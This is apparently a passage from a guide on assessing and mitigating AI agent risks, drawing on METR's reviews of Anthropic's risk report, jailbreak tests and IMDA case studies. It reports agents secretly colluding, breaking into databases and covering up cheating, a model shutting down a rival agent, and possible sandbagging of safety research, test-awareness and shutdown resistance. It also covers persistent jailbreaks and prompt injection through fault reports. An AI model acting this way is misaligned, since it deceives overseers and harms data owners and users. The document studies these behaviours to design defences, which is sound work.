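They call their work a failure-mode analysis. It follows a chain from a hazardous use or behaviour of AI to real effects, large-scale spread, failed intervention, civilisational catastrophe and finally failed recovery. It is not FMEA, and it gives no scores or probabilities. Each link in the chain needs its own argument. Evidence that an agent could black out a country does not show that its people would never recover, still less that everybody elsewhere would die. Human populations are spread widely and live in different conditions, so anyone who claims that extinction would follow has to explain why none of them would survive and adapt.

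The chain can start in several ways. Sienicki and Sienicki discuss autonomous misalignment (a system acting on objectives that conflict with people's interests), harmful human use, organisational failure and competitive deployment. The last two are both sociotechnical, because the danger comes from how institutions use AI. This leaves three kinds of route, which call for different barriers:

| Route | How it could begin in the grid example | A barrier that might stop it |
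|---|---|---|
| AI-driven | The agent withholds warnings because interventions by staff lower its efficiency score. | Sensors that do not depend on the agent |
| AI-enabled | A hostile group uses another agent to attack the grid's controls. | Refusal by that agent, or better security for the grid |
| Sociotechnical | Operators compete to cut costs and dismiss the engineers who can run the grid by hand. | A rule that every operator must keep enough of them |

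On an AI-driven route, a system might seek more resources or continued operation because these could help it achieve many different goals. It need not be conscious or want to hurt anyone. Sienicki and Sienicki stress that not every capable system must behave this way. On an AI-enabled route, the AI may work as intended. On a sociotechnical route, every operator may be acting reasonably, because each may fear that its rivals will cut costs first.

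Some evidence already exists for the early links of the AI-driven route. Breakthrough Journal describes an incident involving Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in which agents communicated secretly through message boards, broke into outside databases and covered up cheating. The journal finds little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition, but that hardly matters for a risk assessment, because the break-in would harm the databases' owners either way. The incident provides no evidence about the later links, such as whether people would fail to stop a much larger attack.

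Sienicki and Sienicki express a concern common to several routes as a gap:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI is AI systems' capacity to do things with serious consequences, and C_control is people's capacity to understand, monitor and interrupt those systems. Neither has an agreed unit, so nobody can calculate G, the gap between them. A growing gap would not prove that control was inadequate, because the existing safeguards might have had a large margin to begin with. The formula is best used as a reminder to check whether safeguards that were sufficient last year still are.

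### The EU's Code of Practice

The EU AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale risks specific to such models' capabilities. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to comply. Its safety and security chapter divides risk identification into two parts.

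In the open part, a developer lists possible risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. It then considers which are systemic, given features such as how fast the harm could spread and whether anyone could reverse it. The developer must draw on information about its own and similar models, including incidents and near misses.

The other part is a fixed list of four risks that every developer must consider:

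- Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.
- Loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Cyberattacks.
- Harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers.

For each risk it identifies, the developer must then build "appropriate" scenarios, which inform its later analysis. Like a risk statement, a scenario describes how the model could lead to the harm. The developer must also estimate probability and severity, but it may use words or broad ranges instead of exact figures.

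The fixed list makes it hard to overlook the four best-known dangers. The open part is weaker because the developer decides how many scenarios are appropriate and how detailed to make them. Slow harms to society can enter the assessment only through the open part.

The Code is voluntary, but developers that do not sign it must show in another way that they meet their obligations. Those obligations have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could enforce them with fines. The Code applies to model developers, so the grid operators in the example could not rely on it for their own use of an agent.

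### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) shows how a developer argues that a catastrophic risk is low. One section covers misalignment in high-stakes settings. *Autonomy Threat Models*, a set of notes on Anthropic's policy, earlier described the harm as an AI system with extensive access to sensitive assets acting in a way that leads to "irreversibly and substantially higher odds of a later global catastrophe". This harm is an increase in risk, so it might hurt nobody at the time. For example, a model that assists with safety research might deliberately do it badly, and people might rely on the results years later.

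Anthropic's argument rests on eight claims, which fall into four groups:

| Question | Anthropic's claims |
|---|---|
| Could the models do it? | They are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. |
| Would they do it? | Expected harm from known misalignment is low. Severe hidden misalignment throughout a model is very unlikely. Expected harm from hidden misalignment that appears only in some contexts is low, and so is the risk from misalignment that somebody engineers deliberately. |
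| Would something stop them? | Safeguards are likely to prevent catastrophic harm in most cases, but only "somewhat likely" to do so if a model has hidden misalignment throughout. |
| Has Anthropic considered every threat? | Its threat modelling is sufficient. |

Anthropic supports its claim that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely by combining four weaker arguments, which draw on earlier models, adversarial training experiments, the training of the current models and tests of their alignment. Such arguments can add up to a strong one only if they are unlikely to fail together. If models behave well because they notice that they are being tested, both the record of earlier models and the tests of current ones are weaker evidence. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic considers it possible that models recognise tests more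 consistently than researchers believe.

Anthropic raised its rating of this risk from "very low" in February to "low" in August, according to the Japanese news report *Mythos 5が「手段を選ばず」「人間を欺き」「競合排除」 AnthropicはフロンティアAIのリスク評価を1段階引き上げ* (ITmedia). In one of the experiments behind the change, Claude Mythos 5 forcibly shut down a rival agent while several agents were sharing a workspace and competing for resources.

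In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on behalf of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Their best guess in October was that the risk had indeed been low in July, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, so they relied more on the answer to the table's first question than on the answers to the next two.

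This support will weaken as models improve. The grid operators would face a similar problem if their agent were safe only because it could not yet control a power station. They would have to reassess it whenever its abilities grew, even if nothing else had changed.

The reviewers found the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk if there had been one. Examples left out of the public version also led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

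Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight because they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages but did neither, and the reviewers did not change any conclusions in response to its comments.

A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), followed in November, this time with access to extensive unpublished data. It examines the danger that AI might speed up AI research. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low in July, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The two judgements are compatible because an early warning threshold is useful only if developers reach it while the risk is still low.

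### ANCHOR's catastrophic-risk scores

Tests can provide evidence for particular links in a pathway, but their scores do not measure the final harm. Song and Qi tested whether a persistent malicious user could get agents to help with serious crimes. They took tasks from US court records and built an AI "auditor" that played the user and tried again when an agent refused. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google model, then read the record of each attempt and rated how much harm the agent's output could make possible, using a seven-level scale with scores from 10 to 100.

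When the researchers simply gave the agents the tasks, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused all of them, GPT-5.2 refused 62% and Gemini 3 Flash refused 5%. None of the eight models tested held out against the persistent auditor. For these three, between 78% and 83% of the records scored above 70, a range that Song and Qi associate with mass casualties or losses in the billions of dollars. Their introduction puts most records at 40 to 55, which is hard to reconcile with those figures unless it means "at least 40 to 55" or refers mainly to the other models. (Developers have since released newer models.)

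None of this harm occurred, because a language model simulated the results of the agents' tools, even when an agent appeared to send a thousand fraudulent emails. The score is the judge's estimate of the harm that might result if somebody used the output in the real world, where a bank might block the payment or the code might not work. The estimate also depends on how the test presents the task. When the auditor could create a realistic workplace around the task, Haiku's average catastrophic-risk score rose from 65.7 to 83.7, while its score for helping with the task fell from 98.6 to 88.2.

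Automated judges also make mistakes. Song and Qi read two GPT-5.2 records that the judge had classified as refusals and found complete harmful material described in the language of safety. The main comparison with the persistent auditor used only 30 tasks, so a result of 80% is compatible with a true share of about 63% to 90%. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* reports that Anthropic advises developers to check AI graders against human experts and to report statistical uncertainty.

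The scores also do not measure how much difference the AI made. The tasks were based on crimes people had already committed, and Anthropic's definition of catastrophe includes only harm that would not have occurred without the model. An agent might allow a criminal to repeat a fraud on thousands of victims, but Song and Qi would need to compare criminals with and without its help to measure that effect.

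In a PRA, the refusal results would support assigning a high probability to one step, that an agent eventually helps a determined user. Assessors would still need separate evidence on how many such users there are, whether the agent's output works, and how often somebody stops these users.

### Harm without a triggering event

Some harm to society builds up without any event that an assessor could list in a table of steps. In the grid example, suppose the country has 200 engineers who can restart the grid by hand, and a restart takes at least 50 of them. Each year 10% of the remaining engineers retire or leave, and the operators do not replace them because the agent does their work. After 14 years only 46 remain, so the country can no longer restart its grid without the agent, even though there has never been a blackout.

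No incident database would record this loss, and California's definition of catastrophe would exclude it because it didn't result from a single incident. No one would have made an obviously bad decision either, since in each of those years it probably seemed wasteful to train engineers for work that the agent already did well.

Sienicki and Sienicki describe a similar process for humanity as a whole. People hand important decisions to AI, their real influence declines, and eventually they have no realistic way to regain it. Delegation alone does not prove this is happening. A society that relies heavily on AI may still be able to overrule it, replace it or reform the institutions that use it. It would be more informative to check whether these options work in practice, for instance by having the engineers run part of the grid without the agent for a day.

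Most gradual harms are less extreme. Workers may lose skills, as in many of La Malfa and colleagues' scenarios, or travellers may stop trusting hotel reviews. Such harms still fit a risk statement if it describes a trend instead of an event:

- The country's 60 million residents lose the ability to restore power without the agent within about 14 years, because operators stop replacing engineers who can restart the grid by hand. Training new ones would take several years.

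The team can then estimate the chance that fewer than 50 engineers will remain by a certain date. This estimate is also sensitive to its assumptions, since the decline would take 28 years if only 5% left each year. But the operators can count their engineers every year and correct the forecast, which they cannot do for a blackout that has never happened.

Gradual harm can also make a sudden catastrophe more likely. In the pathway above, the chance that staff would fail to take control in time was 0.05. With too few engineers left, it might be 0.5 even if the control-room screens worked perfectly. Treating the 0.05 as permanent would hide this tenfold increase in risk, so the register should link the two statements, and somebody should revise the figure as engineers leave.

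## From identified risks to design safeguards

A safeguard is a design feature, limit or procedure that makes a harm less likely or smaller. Each part of a risk statement suggests a different kind of safeguard, so a team that has written its statements well has already done part of the design work.

### A safeguard for each part of the statement

Suppose a theatre uses an agent to answer email, move bookings and refund tickets (the theatre is invented). One entry in its risk register is:

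- The holders of 900 bookings, most of whom have never dealt with the agent, lose their seats two days before a show. The agent takes an email about one cancelled matinee to cover the whole week, cancels every booking and puts the seats back on sale. The theatre cannot return seats that other people have since bought.

| Part of the statement | Kind of safeguard | At the theatre |
|---|---|---|
| Harmed party | Notice, consent, redress | Email ticket holders before a cancellation takes effect, give them a number that a person answers, and pay for wasted train fares. |
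| Mechanism | Removed tools, narrower permissions, checks | Remove the tool that cancels a whole performance. Let the agent cancel bookings only for performances that staff have marked as cancelled. |
| Scale | Spending caps, rate limits, staged release, undo | Allow 20 cancellations an hour, and hold each seat for 24 hours before reselling it. |

IMDA advises organisations to tell users, at the point of interaction, that they are dealing with an agent. It also advises them to explain what the agent may do, how it uses people's data and which person to contact if it malfunctions, and to obtain users' consent where necessary. This information helps a customer chatting with the theatre's agent, but most of the 900 ticket holders would never see a notice in the chat window. The theatre therefore has to write to them, and they must be able to claim their train fares without knowing that an agent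 was involved.

Removing the bulk-cancellation tool helps whether the agent misreads an email or follows an attacker's instructions. But the agent could still cancel 900 bookings one at a time, so the theatre also needs the narrower permission.

The rate limit reduces the harm only if staff notice the problem in time. If they notice within three hours, the agent will have cancelled at most 60 bookings. Cancelling all 900 takes 45 hours, so if nobody looks from Friday evening to Sunday evening, every booking will have been cancelled and the first seats released will already be back on sale. The theatre therefore also needs an alert when the agent reaches its limit. Staff will have to lift the limit when a performance really is cancelled.

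*Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of safety research, describes similar layers, including spending caps, dry runs and "compensating actions", such as a refund that offsets a wrong charge. It notes a recurring drawback: stricter rules may also block harmless but unusual requests.

### Singapore's factors for impact and likelihood

IMDA lists factors that make an agent riskier, some because they increase the impact of a failure and others because they make one more likely. The examples are condensed from its own:

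| Affects | Factor | Lower risk | Higher risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | Field and use | Summarises internal meetings | Carries out financial transactions |
| Impact | Sensitive data | Sees only public information | Sees customers' personal data |
| Impact | External systems | Uses only internal or isolated tools | Sends data to other companies' services |
| Impact | Scope of actions | Reads a database | Writes to it, or controls a whole computer |
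| Impact | Reversibility | Schedules meetings | Sends email to outsiders |
| Likelihood | Autonomy | Follows a set procedure | Chooses every step itself |
| Likelihood | Task complexity | Extracts action points from a transcript | Applies a subtle policy on sharing data |
| Likelihood | External systems | Reads pages that trusted staff maintain | Reads the open web |
| Likelihood | Outside supplier | The organisation built it and can inspect it | A vendor reveals little about how it works |
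| Likelihood | System complexity | One agent works through a sequence | Several agents interact and hand over tasks |

External systems appear twice because data can leave and attacks can enter through them. Apart from the field of use, an organisation can change most of these factors through design. For example, the theatre's 24-hour hold improves reversibility, and its narrower permission reduces the scope of actions. IMDA also notes that an ordinary program with fixed steps suits some tasks better than an agent.

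None of the factors directly measures how many people a failure would affect or whether they chose to deal with the agent. Two agents could match on every line of the table while one serves 50 people and the other 5 million. The risk statement therefore has to specify who would be harmed and how widely.

### Rules in the prompt and rules in the system

A theatre could tell its agent in a prompt never to cancel a performance that is going ahead, or it could program the cancellation tool to reject such requests. IMDA prefers the second approach, especially for higher-risk actions, because a model may fail to follow an instruction but cannot call a tool blocked by access controls. It makes an exception for risks that are hard to express as fixed rules, such as harmful content, which another model may detect better. Where a limit is less reliable, IMDA recommends more monitoring or human review.

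One of IMDA's case studies is a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the director of human resources issues a digital credential that specifies which employees' records the agent may use, the limits on expenses and the largest total it may transfer. Protected hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks any that the credential does not allow. Salaries and bank details stay in the hardware, and the agent receives only reference numbers, so a prompt injection cannot make it reveal the underlying data. The cap on the total would not catch an error that overpaid one employee and underpaid another by the same amount, so individual payments need their own checks.

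Good evidence supports enforcing rules outside the model. Hong, She and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety*, studied three benchmarks for specialised agents whose rules were precise enough to check. When the rules appeared only in the prompt, agents broke enforceable rules in 20% to 78% of tasks. Ordinary program checks eliminated a large class of these violations. The agents still completed at least as many tasks as before, possibly because a blocked call gives an agent clear feedback, so it can try a permitted action instead of finishing with the wrong result.

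A better model also helps, but doesn't guarantee that the agent will follow the rules. On one benchmark, replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 reduced the share of runs that broke a rule from 52% to 20%. Hong and colleagues describe an airline agent that cancelled a flight the passenger had already taken. A cancellation tool that checked the flight's status would have prevented this with either model.

Hong and colleagues found that programs could enforce 74% of the rules they analysed, and that 95% of these needed only simple checks. The other 26% still depended on judgement. A general-purpose agent would probably have a larger share of such rules, because nobody can list in advance everything it should and should not do. Of the 80 safety and security benchmarks they reviewed, 85% stated no verifiable requirement. A risk statement can help to produce one. For example, "do not cancel bookings by mistake"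 is impossible to program, but it can be rewritten as "cancel bookings only for performances that staff have marked as cancelled", which takes a few lines of code.

*Masked Erosion* (2026) deleted two instructions from a retail agent's prompt, one to verify customers' identities and one to ask for confirmation before changing anything. The rate of violations changed by at most five percentage points. The instructions added little in this set-up because the tools already enforced the identity check and the agent asked for confirmation before all 136 changes even without being told to.

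A team that tests safeguards by removing them one at a time could draw the wrong conclusion from such a result. If either of two safeguards is enough to prevent a harm, removing one will make no difference in a test, and the team may then delete it and rely entirely on the other. A low starting rate has a similar effect. In another of the paper's tests, four kinds of prompt injection succeeded in only 6 of 240 runs with no safeguard at all, which left little for a safeguard to improve. (Other models and attacks have produced far worse results on the same benchmark.)

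Narrower permissions can also greatly reduce excessive actions. *SkillScope* (2026) examined "skills", packages of instructions and code that add abilities to an agent. It restricted 95 skills that had used more access than their tasks required, after which only 13 still did. Excessive actions fell from 279 to 31.

Safeguards can also stop useful work. *AgentGuard* (2026) added 15 guardrails to a coding agent and ran it 300 times on 100 tasks. In 55 runs (18%), the agent lost useful work, mainly because it gave up on a feasible task after a guardrail blocked it. This seems to conflict with Hong and colleagues' finding that agents completed at least as many tasks with safeguards as without. The results may differ because of what happens after a block. If the theatre's tool refuses a cancellation, it should also report that staff have not marked the performance as cancelled, so that the agent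 can ask them.

These studies count broken rules, excessive access and abandoned tasks in tests, but none measures how much harm a safeguard prevented in real use.

### Staged release and undo

A staged release limits the breadth of harm by exposing few people or systems to an agent until its operator knows more about how it fails. According to IMDA, GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency, began introducing coding agents this way in October 2025. At first, only GovTech's own employees could use them, and only on non-critical systems, and the agents could not connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol. Meanwhile, GovTech built central logging and a list of approved connections. In the second phase, it is extending access to developers in other agencies, and then to contractors. The case study reports no error rates for either phase, so it doesn't show how much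 harm the staged release avoided.

Undo is harder than it sounds. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, analysed 95 failed runs of systems with several agents. Returning the agent's own memory and plans to an earlier point would have been enough in 35 of them. In 56 runs, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would simply have followed again. Something flagged a problem in 31% of the runs, but no response removed the faulty information from the system. (A language model did the analysis, and rated its confidence as high for only 38 of the 95 runs.)

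Restoring an agent to an earlier state also does not undo its effects on the outside world. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where some files were. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and waited for a reply for the remaining 81 turns. Resetting its memory would not have restored the account's name. A restored agent can also repeat an action that has already taken effect, such as a payment.

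*Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of the 435 works it surveyed included any way to roll back an agent's decisions or their effects. Methods for undoing effects outside the agent, such as payments and deletions, were rarer still. *Revisable by Design* (2026) suggests sorting an agent's actions by reversibility before it starts. Reading a file leaves nothing to undo, some actions can be undone by an exact opposite, and others can't be fully reversed.

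When an action can't be undone once its effects are final, the best available safeguard is often a delay during which it can still be reversed. For example, a theatre cannot take a seat back from somebody who has bought it in good faith, but it can easily restore a cancelled booking while the seat is on hold.

### Dayos's three tiers

Dayos, a company that sells AI automation to businesses, replaced its own system for IT requests with an agent. According to IMDA's case study, it first scored every type of request on three questions:

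- How bad would it be if the agent got this wrong?
- Can anyone undo the action?
- Is it realistic for a person to review each step?

The scores placed each type in one of three tiers:

| Tier | Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: low severity, fully reversible | 60% | Password resets, access requests | Acts once the user confirms its proposal. A reviewer audits a sample every two weeks. |
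| 2: moderate severity, partly reversible | 30% | Failed connections between systems, changes to the list of accounts | Investigates and proposes a fix. An engineer must approve it. |
| 3: high severity, hard to reverse | 10% | Changes to live systems, security or permissions | Nothing. People do the work. |

Dayos supplied these figures and reported that the change took 45 days and saved $121,000 a year in licence fees. It gave no error rates. The percentages are shares of requests, so they do not show how the risk divides between the tiers, since one bad change to a live system might do more damage than many failed password resets.

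It makes sense to score each type of request instead of the agent as a whole, because one agent may do both trivial and dangerous work. Asking whether review is realistic also keeps a company from relying on approvals that nobody has time to give.

The first tier looks less safe when one considers who might be harmed. Suppose an intruder poses as an employee and requests a password reset. The agent proposes the reset, and the intruder, as the user, confirms it. The company can reverse the reset by changing the password again, but it can't undo the harm from the emails the intruder has read, and the next audit could be two weeks away. Scoring this risk properly requires tracing the consequences of the agent's action, and the safeguard it needs is a check of the requester's identity.

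The second tier depends on how carefully engineers read the proposals. IMDA recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an agent's proposals and how quickly they respond. Very few rejections or very fast responses may mean reviewers are approving proposals without reading them. IMDA also advises that the system refuse an action by default when no reviewer is available.

### Control levels and residual risk

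*With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* goes further in linking risks to safeguards. In its Agentic Risk and Capability Framework, the register that comes from enumerating an agent's parts and abilities also lists recommended controls for each risk. Every control is meant to reduce either the impact of a failure or its likelihood, and has one of three levels:

| Level | What the organisation should do | Example |
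|---|---|---|
| 0, cardinal | Adopt it as it stands | Run code that the agent writes only in an isolated environment, with network access blocked by default. |
| 1, standard | Adopt it or adapt it meaningfully | Let the agent only propose transactions, and have a separate controller carry them out. |
| 2, best practice | Consider it for high-risk systems | Confirm suspicious transactions through a second channel. |

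In the paper's example of a web research agent, the ten risks the company keeps lead to 17 controls. A second example, an agent that builds and launches web apps, has 25 relevant risks and needs many more controls. This agent has more abilities, and its company chose a lower threshold for taking a risk seriously.

The levels help a team with little time decide which safeguards to start with, but they are not always consistent. Human approval for "high-impact actions" is a Level 1 control under several risks, while human confirmation for "high-impact or irreversible tool actions" is Level 0 under another. A team could treat nearly the same safeguard as optional in one place and compulsory in another, and would do best to follow the stricter version. The paper also says that nobody has yet evaluated the framework empirically, so the levels reflect its developers' judgement.

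Residual risk is what remains after the controls are in place. The framework's developers expect it to be significant for agents and name two common sources. A control may be weak, as when a filter trained on past prompt injections misses a new kind. Or two abilities may be dangerous only in combination, so controls chosen for each separately leave a gap. If the remaining risk is unacceptable, the organisation must add further measures. IMDA says that some risk will always remain and that the organisation must decide whether it is tolerable.

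Risk also arises when an agent has a second, unguarded route to the same action. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (2026) found that agent projects may protect one way of reaching files, commands or passwords but set less clear limits on a similar one. The theatre would have this problem if its cancellation tool checked the schedule but the agent could also edit bookings directly in a spreadsheet.

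A practical way to record residual risk is to rewrite the risk statement as though the safeguards were working. The theatre's revised statement might be that 60 ticket holders have an anxious afternoon before staff restore their bookings. It should appear beside the original, with a note that the lower figure assumes somebody answers the alert within three hours. A manager can then judge whether the remaining harm is acceptable and whether the assumption is believable.

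### Bow-tie diagrams

A bow-tie diagram shows several causes and consequences of one event together. The event is the knot in the middle. Causes lead into it from the left, with preventive controls in their way, and consequences lead out to the right, past protective controls. For the theatre, the event is that the agent cancels bookings for a performance that is going ahead:

| Cause | Preventive control | Consequence | Protective control |
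|---|---|---|---|
| The agent misreads an email. | It may cancel only what staff have marked as cancelled. | Ticket holders lose their seats. | The theatre holds seats for 24 hours. |
| A customer's message contains hidden instructions. | The same permission applies, and a filter checks messages. | Ticket holders waste money on travel. | The theatre warns them early and refunds their fares. |
| Staff mark the wrong performance. | A second person confirms the change. | The theatre loses the income from the show. | A limit on cancellations stops the loss from growing. |

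Any cause in the table can lead to any of the consequences, so the diagram contains nine possible risk statements. It also makes missing controls easy to see. If the theatre had only the first preventive control, no preventive control would address the third cause, because the agent would be correctly following a mistaken schedule. The protective controls would still help, since they do not depend on the cause.

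A bow-tie diagram is less useful for showing that two controls could fail together, as a filter and an agent might if both are built on the same model.

### What IBM's developers noticed and did

In *The Perils of Agency*, Lee, He and colleagues (2026) used bow-tie diagrams to study how developers deal with risks in practice. They interviewed 35 IBM developers who had built agents for users, for about an hour each. The developers discussed the risks that concerned them, ranked five that were relevant to their product, and drew a bow-tie for one that their team had tried to reduce.

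| Risk | Developers who raised it |
|---|---|
| Inaccuracy, which gets worse over many steps | 19 |
| Actions that nobody can explain or trace | 16 |
| Leaks of confidential or personal information | 14 |
| Misuse of, or attacks on, tools and connected systems | 10 |
| Agents that break their own rules | 8 |
| Behaviour that nobody can reproduce | 8 |
| Unclear responsibility for the agent's actions | 8 |

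Some of the risks had already appeared in practice. A cybersecurity team had flagged one developer's agent for trying to find and delete a computer's root folder, which contains all its other files and folders.

The developers prioritized risks that threatened the product. When explaining their rankings, 14 mentioned the agent's task performance, 13 user adoption, 12 failures after launch, 11 regulatory compliance, and nine business aims. They paid much less attention to wider concerns such as job losses and users' privacy.

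The teams in Lee and colleagues' study organised their search for risks around making the product useful and launching it, so they had few occasions to discuss wider harms. Lee and colleagues do not conclude that the developers were unaware of such harms. Safeguards also required money and time, as 22 developers noted, and 15 said they had limited responsibility for risks that came from other teams' components or seemed to be somebody else's job. One said, "I'm the tech guy," and left regulation to the organisation. Allmendinger and colleagues found a similar pattern in companies' filings, which mostly omitted harm to society. A risk register that requires each entry to name a harmed party would not remove these pressures, but it would make the omission of people outside the company harder to overlook.

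Many of the safeguards made the agents less agentic:

- Seven developers reduced autonomy, for example by asking users to approve deletions.
- Eight limited the tools an agent could use or how it could use them.
- Five gave it easier or narrower goals.
- Fifteen restricted its ability to adapt, with fixed steps, responses or formats.

One developer had replaced a keyword search with an agent to make it more adaptable, and now described the agent as a "predefined workflow". Another said, "the more you limit these tools, the less valued [it] is".

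Limiting an agent's autonomy can make it less useful, but only if that autonomy helps with the task. If a fixed workflow answers customers' questions just as well, users lose nothing. Hong and colleagues' results suggest that specialised agents can often work under strict limits without completing fewer tasks. The trade-off is harder for an agent meant to handle unforeseen requests.

The developers also doubted their safeguards. Seventeen worried that controls behaved inconsistently, partly because many, such as a second agent that checks the first, also relied on language models. One admitted that a disclaimer was "a crappy solution". Ten struggled to assess the risks, often because they had no reliable examples of correct behaviour to test against.

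All the developers worked for one company, so the results may not apply elsewhere. Lee and colleagues also recruited only people who had already worked on reducing such risks, so the group is probably more aware of them than most developers are. The numbers are counts of people who raised a subject in an interview, and someone who did not mention job losses may still have thought about them.

### Safeguards that assume a cooperative agent

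The Berkeley Profile, whose list of risks includes agents that undermine shutdown, has drawn criticism for its safeguards. Stanford Law School's article of March 2026 argues that they "assume away the condition they are meant to address". It makes three main objections:

| Safeguard, as the article describes it | Objection |
|---|---|
| A person reviews the agent's work after a certain time or number of tool calls. | The agent may already have made the decisions that matter. |
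| Automatic and manual shutdown | An agent pursuing a goal may treat shutdown as an obstacle. Stopping it also does not stop other agents to which it has passed tasks. |
| Permissions and levels of autonomy set in advance | Agents choose tools, request permissions and delegate in ways that nobody specified at launch. |

The article recommends approval before sensitive actions, dry runs that compare an intended action with the approved ones, and a shutdown process that also isolates the agent and reverses its changes. These safeguards come from the author's own catalogue of 48 controls. The article promotes the catalogue but reports no tests of the controls.

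A shutdown command that the agent must carry out depends on the agent's cooperation, but a safeguard that works outside the agent does not. If the theatre's payment system stops accepting the agent's credentials, the block works whatever the agent's goals are. *Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (2026) makes the general case for this approach. It argues that an action is harmful when it exceeds the authority the user granted, and that a model cannot reliably judge this because its input does not contain the necessary information. A separate check at the point of action can compare the action with the authority granted.

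According to the article, the Profile already recommends giving agents only the permissions they need, and an organisation can enforce those permissions outside the model. For example, a refund limit can stay at $200 however often an agent changes its plans. The article's preferred filter, a list of allowed actions, also requires somebody to decide in advance what to allow. IMDA recommends permissions that expire and that an agent cannot pass on. This partly answers the second objection to shutdown, because other agents would lose access even if nobody knew they were running.

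This reply works only if the agent cannot change the limits. An agent that manages user accounts might be able to give itself a new credential, which is one reason Dayos does not let its agent change permissions.

The objection to late review is harder to answer, because a series of actions can cause harm even when each one is permitted. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) notes that the EU AI Act requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems, but that when agents delegate to one another, people may never see the intermediate results. Requiring approval at every step would soon exhaust the reviewers, but Shang and colleagues found that removing approval can itself make agents act less safely.

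Suppose the theatre's agent is allowed to move any booking to a seat of the same price. Over a month it moves 30 wheelchair users to the back of the hall, one at a time, because that makes it easier to seat large groups together. Each move is within its permissions, so a check on single actions would approve all of them. A weekly count of moved wheelchair bookings would reveal the pattern by the second week, but the theatre would set up that count only if somebody had listed wheelchair users among the people the agent could harm.

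## A worked example: an agent with access to a company's database

A firm with nine employees, four of them engineers, sells appointment and record-keeping software to 120 veterinary clinics. The engineers use a coding agent that can change the live database, which holds the clinics' appointments, treatment notes and prescriptions. (The firm and all its figures are invented.)

### What the agent can do

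| Tool | What the agent may do with it | Human approval |
|---|---|---|
| Command line on an engineer's laptop | Run programs and read or change any file | None |
| Test database | Read, change and delete made-up records | None |
| Live database | Read and change the clinics' records | Only for changes to the database's structure |
| Cloud provider's control tool | Start, stop and delete servers and storage | None |
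| Support inbox | Read fault reports and reply to them | None |
| Release tool | Publish new code to all the clinics | An engineer approves each release |

The agent can delete storage without approval because it removes test servers several times a day, and the engineers grew tired of confirming each deletion. The cloud provider takes a snapshot of the live database every night but keeps it in the same storage as the database. The newest copy anywhere else is one an engineer made by hand ten weeks ago.

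### Six risk statements

The engineers first list everybody the agent could affect. They then ask how each tool could harm those people, and where text from strangers could reach the agent. Their register has six entries:

| Harmed party | Mechanism | Scale | Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| The firm | Error: to speed up a slow report, the agent rents 200 servers and leaves them running over a holiday. | A bill of $50,000, about a month's wages | A spending cap at the cloud provider |
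| Client clinics | Error: while clearing up after a test, the agent deletes the storage that holds the live database and its snapshots. | All 120 clinics lose ten weeks of records and work on paper for a day. | Separate backups, and approval for deletion |
| Pet owners | Attack: a fault report contains hidden instructions, and the agent replies with owners' addresses and kennel bookings. | Burglars could learn when 90,000 owners are away, and nobody can recall the list. | No access to the live database for an agent that reads fault reports |
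| Pet owners | Error: the agent merges two records that it takes for duplicates, and an allergy warning disappears. | Few animals, but one could die. | The clinic confirms each merge. |
| The firm's engineers | Gradual harm: they leave all database work to the agent and within three years can no longer do it themselves. | Four people, who may struggle to find other jobs and would need months to relearn the work | Each engineer regularly restores a backup by hand. |
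| A charity that runs a register of lost pets | Error: the agent tests new code by sending the register thousands of requests, and it goes offline. | For a weekend, people who find a stray cannot trace its owner. | Tests use a dummy register. |

The entry about the engineers affects the one about the clinics, because engineers who have forgotten how the database works will take longer to restore it and will be worse at judging deletion requests. Restoring a backup by hand gives them practice and shows whether the backup works.

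### The scale of one entry

To estimate the clinics' loss, suppose each clinic adds 50 records a day and opens for ten hours. An hour without the software costs a clinic $100, and a lost record costs $2 in staff time to rebuild or do without. If the agent deletes the database, the clinics lose 50 working days of records:

- Records: 120 × 50 × 50 = 300,000, which cost $600,000.
- Outage: 120 clinics × 10 hours × $100 = $120,000.

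The total is $720,000, or $6,000 for each clinic. With a 2% chance of such a deletion each year, the expected harm is 0.02 × $720,000 = $14,400 a year.

Suppose the firm copies the database every night to a second provider, using a password the agent cannot access. At worst the clinics lose one day of records, and engineers restore the rest in five hours. The loss falls to 6,000 × $2 + 120 × 5 × $100 = $72,000, while the chance of a deletion stays at 2%.

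Alternatively, the firm could require an engineer to approve every deletion. If engineers stop nine in ten mistaken deletions, the chance falls to 0.2%, but a mistaken deletion that gets through does as much damage as before.

| Safeguards | Chance per year | Records lost | Outage | Loss if it happens | Expected harm per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 2% | 300,000 | 10 hours | $720,000 | $14,400 |
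| Separate backups | 2% | 6,000 | 5 hours | $72,000 | $1,440 |
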